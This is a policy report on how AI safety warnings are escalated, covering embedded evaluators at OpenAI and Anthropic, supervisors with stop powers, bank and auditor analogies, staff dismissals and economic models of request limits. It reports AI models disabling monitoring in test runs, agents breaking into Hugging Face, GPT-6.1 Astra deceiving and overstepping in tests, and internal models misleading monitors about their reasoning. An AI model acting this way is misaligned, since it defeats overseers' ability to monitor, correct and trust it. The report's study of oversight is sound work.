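Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for handling serious findings. In the simplest, the evaluator tells the company and there is no agreed next step. METR's visit to Anthropic seems to be an example. The arrangement makes it easier for a company to let evaluators in, because it requires little beyond the company's existing procedures. But the finding may never reach anyone senior, and the evaluator has no one else to turn to if the response is inadequate.

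Under a slightly more demanding arrangement, the evaluator must share her findings with a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to review them and oversee the response. The team whose work she is criticising then no longer controls the response, and an existing company can adopt the arrangement easily. But the officer also works for the company and may have reasons to play down an awkward finding. Even if he agrees with her, he may fail to persuade the chief executive.

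She could then go to an oversight body, such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Her concern would be reconsidered by people who did not make the original decision and who may have the authority to require action. This helps only if they are independent of management and can make management obey. A committee that meets once a quarter would also be of little use if she needs an answer within days.

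Finally, the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted account of her concerns, perhaps only where she suspected a crime or an imminent threat to safety. She and the company would agree beforehand which body should receive it and what she must leave out. A government may be able to investigate and order changes when the company's own governance has failed. But companies currently choose whether to host evaluators, and many might decline if a visit could lead to a report to the authorities.

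Charnock and colleagues would use the last three in turn, though they accept that the government step may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. That order seems right, since most findings will resemble the subagent bug and need only a competent engineer.

They do not settle what should trigger escalation, which they call "an important design question". For the evaluator with three bad runs in two hundred, this may be the most important question. If escalation requires strong evidence of danger, she has to keep testing while the launch goes ahead. If any unresolved worry is enough, the committee may receive so many escalations that its members start asking for a repeat limit.

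A short visit also limits how often an evaluator can ask. If she leaves after three weeks, she may not learn whether the company fixed the problem until her next visit, and there may not be one. That can prevent a second warning more effectively than a written limit would. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence instead, with detailed public reports at least every quarter that list the recommendations the company has not yet addressed. An ignored warning could then reappear in each report without a new request from the evaluator.

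### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from their reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

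More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, control their own reports and take no payment that depends on what they find.
- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
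- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to communicate with the company's board promptly and without filtering.
- Companies should not retaliate against them, including through lawsuits, and their funding should survive an unflattering report.
- Their access should match that of highly privileged employees doing similar work, and include candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

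The signatories did not ask for the power to halt anything. That may have been sensible, because companies that had only just agreed to let evaluators in might well have refused. But a company could meet all five conditions and still launch a model over every evaluator's objections. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions.

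OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors a few days after the forum's letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a launch should wait, because publicity is the strongest pressure an outsider can apply, and it may come after the launch.

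### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the assessors' announcements, OpenAI's descriptions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may publish |
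|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings as the work goes on; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study of monitoring is planned | Findings, after redactions |
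| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks | A report on released models only, after redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. They can also read transcripts and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good way to handle repeated requests because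 readers can judge whether Transluce asked for too much or OpenAI gave too little.

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If the model that switched off its recording program were one of these, the public would not hear about it from Transluce, but the Safety and Security Committee would, because it receives the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce can also take disputes over access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's published concerns policy does not give the company's own employees this direct route. The committee, with the full board, can delay a release, so Transluce can make its case to people who are able to stop one. They don't have to agree or reply by a certain date, and a launch can go ahead while they consider the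 case. Neither the terms Transluce lists nor the disclosure terms Apollo announced include a power to impose a hold.

The rules for talking to staff are tighter. According to NPR, if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantial conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits in public as an essential part of the agreement.

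An engineer who knows that a test was rushed will probably hesitate to tell an outsider if the company has to be part of the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

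OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But a limited pilot can still be useful. METR is free to choose its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and its earlier work at Anthropic, though also narrow, found real flaws. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but he also said plainly that it had not kept the pledge.

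The argument grew sharper in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that such limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation. The pilot is still running, and its reports may show whose account was more accurate. The dispute shows how much an outside evaluator's influence depends on its contract, because an evaluator who sees one part of one training run will find it hard to argue that a company should stop another.

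### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor with the power to stop any action on a short, published list. She might work in the company's building, but her funding would come from elsewhere and she would not take orders from the company. If the list included starting a very large training run, the company could not begin one while she objected.

The supervisor would also read the full record of each important decision, including who challenged it and who went ahead anyway. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that a junior researcher could object without being punished for it later. Access to the full record could help the evaluator in the example more than the veto would, because the supervisor would see her objection even if the release team had dismissed it.

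The best part of the design is that the supervisor can block only a short list of actions. This limits how much trouble a mistaken or obstructive supervisor can cause, and the company knows in advance where it might have to stop. But somebody has to predict which actions will be dangerous. If the list covers public releases but not internal use, the supervisor could block a launch but could not stop employees who had already been using the model for six weeks.

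Rosenbacke and colleagues propose acting in stages. For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds each power and to record their decisions. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to order a stop, and a law would make that power hard to withdraw. They looked at fifty older mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because they looked only at rules that lasted, and we don't know how many voluntary first steps came to nothing.

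They also want companies to show that a stop works, by using it or testing it under independent observation, or admit they have done neither. They don't want to score a supervisor by her number of stops. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control. That seems right, because a company that expects a veto may fix the problem first.

### What bank supervision suggests

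Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their supervisor to bank supervision, which they say began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. Britain fits this account fairly well. The Bank of England relied largely on custom and persuasion until Parliament gave it formal powers over banks in 1979, after a crisis among smaller lenders. The British case suggests that the voluntary stage can last a long time and may end only after a failure.

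Modern bank supervisors have much of what AI evaluators are asking for. The main American supervisor of national banks keeps staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues, and certain senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Banks generally pay for their supervision through compulsory levies, so a bank cannot withdraw funding over a report it dislikes, whereas a company that hires its own evaluator can.

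A supervisor with access, staff and legal authority can still fail to prevent a collapse, as happened at Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action. It also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank over about a decade. It never used its strongest power, which was to withdraw the bank's licence. In March 2023, after customers withdrew huge sums, the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover by UBS.

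FINMA later argued that its legal powers had been too weak, and asked for the power to fine banks and hold senior managers personally responsible. The argument has some merit. Its options ranged from criticism and corrective orders, which the bank could withstand, to closing one of the country's largest banks, which might have caused the panic it was meant to prevent. A regulator in that position can keep finding problems for years without closure ever seeming justified.

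This is a reason to give an AI supervisor smaller powers that she can use often. A company can resume a paused training run, whereas a bank that loses its licence is unlikely to reopen. A pause would still be expensive, and she could face intense pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A supervisor who idles that much equipment because of three odd runs will have to justify her decision well.

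The comparison with banks is weakest on the evidence available to supervisors. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, and American law requires them to take stronger action as it falls below successive set levels, which makes it harder for a nervous regulator to wait. Nobody has an equally accepted measure of how close a model is to escaping control, so an AI supervisor would have to rely much more on judgement and could put off a hard decision, as FINMA did.

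### What an auditor must do about a crime

American financial auditors cannot halt a company's business either, but the law tells them exactly what to do when managers ignore a serious finding. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when an auditor comes across signs that a client may have broken the law. The steps are:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
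2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation, the auditor reports directly to the full board as soon as practicable.
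4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in that time, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the SEC. The auditor may also resign, but still has to send it.

Once the full board has the report, the regulator should know within two business days, even if the directors would rather keep quiet. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send one. An embedded evaluator has no comparable duty. If she and the company disagree, she has to decide whether to risk her access by taking the matter further, and a legal obligation would take some of that burden off her.

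Auditors have rarely made such reports to the SEC. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, counted 29 in roughly the first seven years of the law, when thousands of companies were audited every year. The figure is old, and it has two plausible explanations. Managers may usually fix a problem when they know the auditor's next step is the SEC, in which case the rule works well even though few reports are made. Or auditors may avoid reaching conclusions that would oblige them to report a paying client. Those years included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so the low number can't simply mean that there was little to report.

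The deadlines would suit the evaluator's case well. If she reported to the board on Tuesday, the directors would have to notify a regulator by Wednesday. If they didn't, she would notify the regulator herself on Thursday. But the earlier steps have no fixed deadline, and an auditor can spend weeks deciding whether management has responded properly.

Financial auditors also have leverage that evaluators lack. A listed company needs an auditor's report on its annual accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign creates a problem managers have to solve. OpenAI does not need Transluce's signature to release a model. Illinois has moved a little in this direction with SB 315, which, according to Charnock and colleagues, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law but does not decide whether a particular model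 can be released.

Section 10A applies to illegal acts, and an AI evaluator may not have found one. A model that switches off its recording program in three runs out of two hundred could be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. A similar duty for AI evaluators would have to be triggered by danger, such as a model disabling its monitoring during a test. The company and the evaluator would have to agree on that trigger before anyone had a launch date to protect.

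## What has happened when AI company staff raised alarms?

Most of the public cases come from OpenAI. Its staff have taken warnings to managers, executives, directors and the press, and the company has halted work several times. But the stops it announced in August and September 2026 followed a break-in or worrying test results, and OpenAI has not attributed any of them to an employee's request.

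### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

They were not warning about a particular model. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to make four promises:

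- Companies would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away money a person had already earned.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Staff could also raise them openly, including with the public, if they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

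One signatory, Saunders, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the process for raising concerns should not depend on trusting the company to handle them properly. He distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. They wanted staff to be free to disclose other information as a last resort, but didn't ask for the power to stop anything.

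Companies have made the most progress on dropping bans on criticism. OpenAI had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. After some pushback, OpenAI said it would release past employees from them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, gave the company credit for this but said staff might still fear being fired or sued. Anthropic now makes a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

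AI companies have partly answered the request for an anonymous process. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a procedure that takes an anonymous concern to an independent expert body. California's SB 53 has since added quarterly reports to directors.

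The last request remains largely unmet in the United States, because SB 53 does not protect public disclosure. The EU directive protects it only in narrow circumstances.

A dispute from the same period suggests why the signatories wanted a safe route to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about protecting the company's model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies. By his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. He says the company told him that without the security memo he would have received only a warning. Mowshowitz had seen no denial of Aschenbrenner's account.

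### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI engineers who saw unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 did not grasp its significance until the July audit, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite a brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. OpenAI revealed the break-in on 21 July. It did so only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026).

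It is unclear whether any of the engineers reported the traffic to a manager in May. If they thought it was a minor fault, they had no reason to raise an alarm, and a better escalation channel would not have helped.

Two OpenAI employees gave a much more explicit warning months before the break-in. They told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described this exchange in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October, citing *The New York Times*. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

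This account was relayed through several people, and it leaves out who the executives were, exactly what the employees wanted and whether they tried again. But OpenAI's own statements support the substance of the warning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Constantin also reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The test somewhat favors the monitors, because OpenAI built them after it knew what had gone wrong. Still, better monitoring might have given staff a day to act.

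The two employees reached people who had the power to change the schedule. This is the clearest public case of executives hearing a specific safety warning and going ahead anyway. A rule guaranteeing the employees a hearing would have added nothing, because they had already had one. Requiring executives to explain their decision in writing might have helped, since an executive may hesitate to write that a launch date matters more than monitoring.

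OpenAI has since made it easier for an alert from its monitoring software to stop work. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An employee's report of the same suspected violation does not create the same expectation of a pause. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said it had also adopted clearer rules for when to escalate concerns, but he did not describe them.

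How much OpenAI disclosed afterwards is still in dispute. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting that the company had given METR and Redwood data on only one week of the agents' activity, and argued that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Koch and his co-authors complain that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

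### Who or what stopped the work?

OpenAI halted several activities that summer and autumn. The table draws on OpenAI's 18 August statement, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

| What stopped | When | Stated cause | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | July | The Hugging Face incident | Some resumed "fairly quickly" with tighter controls |
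| Internal work on the Astra model that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | Tests and expert assessments could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | A significant number of workloads still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Announced 18 August | The incident and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold at 18 August | The same, and a need for more evidence of alignment | No end date given |
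| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed 28 September | Deception and overstepping in internal tests | Release cancelled |

A test threshold explains the partial halt to work on Astra fairly well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach it by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Internal tests showed large advances over a few days in early August. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the critical level, and it announced the halt the next day.

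The process was fast partly because OpenAI accepted uncertain evidence that Astra could carry out such attacks, rather than requiring proof. The framework also required the company to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so nobody had to persuade anyone that a delay was worthwhile. Experts still had to interpret the results, and someone, whom OpenAI has not named, had to decide that the doubt was serious enough to act on.

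On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI released the model that week as GPT-6 Astra, only about four weeks after the pause began.

The two-week training pause and the hold on the largest run look more like executive decisions. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which suggests that no threshold in the framework had required it to stop these runs. Altman has said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff may have urged him to pause, but neither he nor the company has described such a request.

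OpenAI used the two weeks partly to extend its monitoring, which the two employees had called inadequate months earlier. They were right, but OpenAI paused to fix the problem only after the break-in, when the harm was already done and pausing was expensive.

On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown high levels of deception, and it went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The decision seems to have been based on a judgement about test results rather than a published numerical limit. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6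 Astra at working without human help.

Jain explained the decision but did not identify who made it. OpenAI had recently introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company, as Lehane described on 9 September. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed that test or a later review before release. It is still encouraging that OpenAI cancelled a planned product over bad behaviour in testing, before any customer was harmed. The decision was probably easier because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra.

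OpenAI paused work at least one other time. In their letter, House Democrats described a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked the company to keep the pause in place until there is independent oversight.

These stops suggest that a researcher's best chance of getting work paused may come before any dispute, when the company decides what its tests will measure and which results will require a pause. A written threshold covered Astra's hacking ability. A researcher worried about a danger with no threshold has to persuade someone to act, as the two employees tried to do.

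### The three dismissals

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations, but it has not disclosed what they were.

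The three researchers describe the reasons OpenAI gave them differently:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it, but they had not done so. Koch adds that, by her account, she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.
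- Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

On 8 October the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a four-page letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to *The Information*, a technology publication, and denied any improper dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. They wrote that abrupt firings like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

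According to Constantin, OpenAI later dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR. Disappearing messages can help hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and they also delete evidence that might clear an innocent sender. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

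In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule most strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to know what the violations were and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same. None of the three has said that OpenAI dismissed them for asking it to stop a training run or a release, so their case is better evidence about the risks of working closely with outside evaluators, which was part of Korbak's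 job.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI gave a reason other than the warning in her case, as it did in Aschenbrenner's and the October dismissals. Those reasons may have been genuine, but employees who are deciding whether to object may still be deterred, because they can see that several people who spoke up lost their jobs.

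### Warnings that companies tolerated

Some AI staff have criticised their employers in public and kept their jobs. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he stayed at the company. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

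More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

These warnings are serious, but they disrupt a company less than an objection to an imminent launch would. The petition's signatories want governments to slow all AI companies at once, so no company would fall behind its rivals. Hubinger and Pachocki are also senior, and their departure would embarrass their employers. Managers may be less tolerant of a junior employee who wants to delay one product.

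### Disagreement over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or misleading monitors about it.

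Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use and giving customers only limited access through particular products. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about a model that the company cannot control.

Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both replies are promises about what the companies will do for now, and neither contradicts the staff's central claim that the companies do not yet know how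 to make these models safe.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models. The company may already have been planning the pause when Mills published her report, so the timing doesn't prove that the staff brought it about.

Mills did not name the employees, so readers cannot tell how many held each view, how senior they were or whether they had used the formal channels. It is also unclear from her report whether the October dismissals had frightened people into silence. Staff were evidently still arguing inside the companies, and some were willing to talk to a journalist anonymously.

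### Warnings that leave no public record

The public cases probably include too many bitter disputes and too few warnings that worked. If a manager reads the logs, agrees with an employee's warning and quietly delays the launch, there is nothing for a journalist or a senator to find. The same is true if the employee decides not to write to her manager at all. There is no way to tell from these cases whether more successful warnings or more silent employees are missing.

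Warnings that came true are also easier to find. The break-in gave reporters and lawmakers a reason to look for the two employees who had criticised OpenAI's monitoring. If other staff predicted disasters that never happened, or used safety as an excuse to delay a rival team, those episodes probably stayed inside the company. The known cases therefore cannot show what share of alarms are false or how common obstruction is.

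None of the public accounts describes a person who formally asked for the same stop twice, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many concerns their staff raise, how many lead to a change or how many are raised again. OpenAI looks worst in these accounts partly because it had the most publicized incident and disclosed several of its own pauses. The lack of similar stories about Google or Meta could mean their staff have fewer worries, that managers handle them well, or that nobody has spoken publicly.

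Resignations are hard to interpret for the same reason. After a series of safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, told Fortune (2024) he suspected many of them shared his belief that the company was not ready for the systems it was close to building, but he could not speak for all of them.

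## Would a limit on repeated requests improve the warnings or lose some of them?

In theory, a limit could do either. It makes staff more selective, which helps if they have been asking too often. But it also blocks justified requests in any year when there are more dangers than permitted requests. Economists have studied similar problems with bank reports, votes and expert advice, and their models show what has to be true for a limit to help.

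One argument for a limit is that the person who requests a delay pays almost none of its cost. Suppose a researcher can put a launch on hold by filling in a form, and each day of delay costs the company $5 million. If she wants another team's product to launch first, she will ask for holds that do the company more harm than good. A sincere researcher may also ask too often, because colleagues would blame her for failing to warn of a disaster but probably not for a short delay. After ten weak requests, the managers may have stopped reading the evidence she attaches, and they could miss a serious problem in the eleventh.

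### Too many reports can be as bad as none

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) formally models this problem for banks, which have to tell the government about transactions that might be money laundering. In the model, a bank can pay to check a transaction, which gives it useful but imperfect evidence of whether the customer is a criminal. The bank then reports the transaction or stays silent. The government decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

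If the fine is very small, the bank doesn't bother to check. With a moderate fine, it checks and reports only what looks suspicious. With a very large fine, it reports everything to be safe. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering and the bank's checks are right 80% of the time. If the bank reports only suspicious transactions, the chance that a reported one is laundering is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If it reports everything, the chance stays at 10%, and the investigators learn nothing from the reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for the checking and paperwork.

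With the numbers above, a fine can make the bank check transactions without making it report all of them only if checking a transaction costs no more than 2.7 times as much as reporting it. If reporting is nearly free, no such fine exists. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee discourages weak reports but, unlike a cap, still lets a bank that finds fifty launderers report all of them.

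The American figures he collected fit the model. Fines rose, and suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions increased by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This is weak evidence that the extra reports caused the decline, because much else changed in American law enforcement after the September 2001 attacks. Italian data point the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after the authorities inspected them, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

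The banks in the model are fined for failing to report, but AI safety staff probably face more pressure to stay quiet. Nobody fines a researcher for failing to ask for a hold, and after the dismissals at OpenAI she may think speaking up is the greater risk to her job. She can also attach her logs, whereas Takáts assumes that a bank's short report can't convey everything the bank knows. A manager who reads the logs can tell a strong request from a weak one, so ten weak requests needn't stop the manager from recognizing a strong eleventh. The model fits best where staff can trigger a hold by clicking a button and writing a sentence, and nobody has time to ask them why.

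### Giving people a budget of claims

A limit might also make people more honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, start with a vote whose result matters a little to some people and a lot to others. If the organisers ask how much each person cares, everyone will answer "a lot", since there is no penalty for exaggerating. But if there are two votes, and each person may claim to care a lot about only one, they do best to name the one they care about more.

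Over many decisions, each person may make each kind of claim only as often as that kind of case really occurs. If one launch in ten is dangerous, a researcher may call one launch in ten dangerous. If she used a claim on a rival's harmless product, she would have one fewer for launches that frightened her. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the results approach those of a group in which everyone tells the truth. They credit an earlier version of the idea to the economist Robert Townsend, who in 1982 studied insurance that limited how many times a person could claim to have had a bad year. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened one of the bounds in the published paper, but the main theorem still holds.

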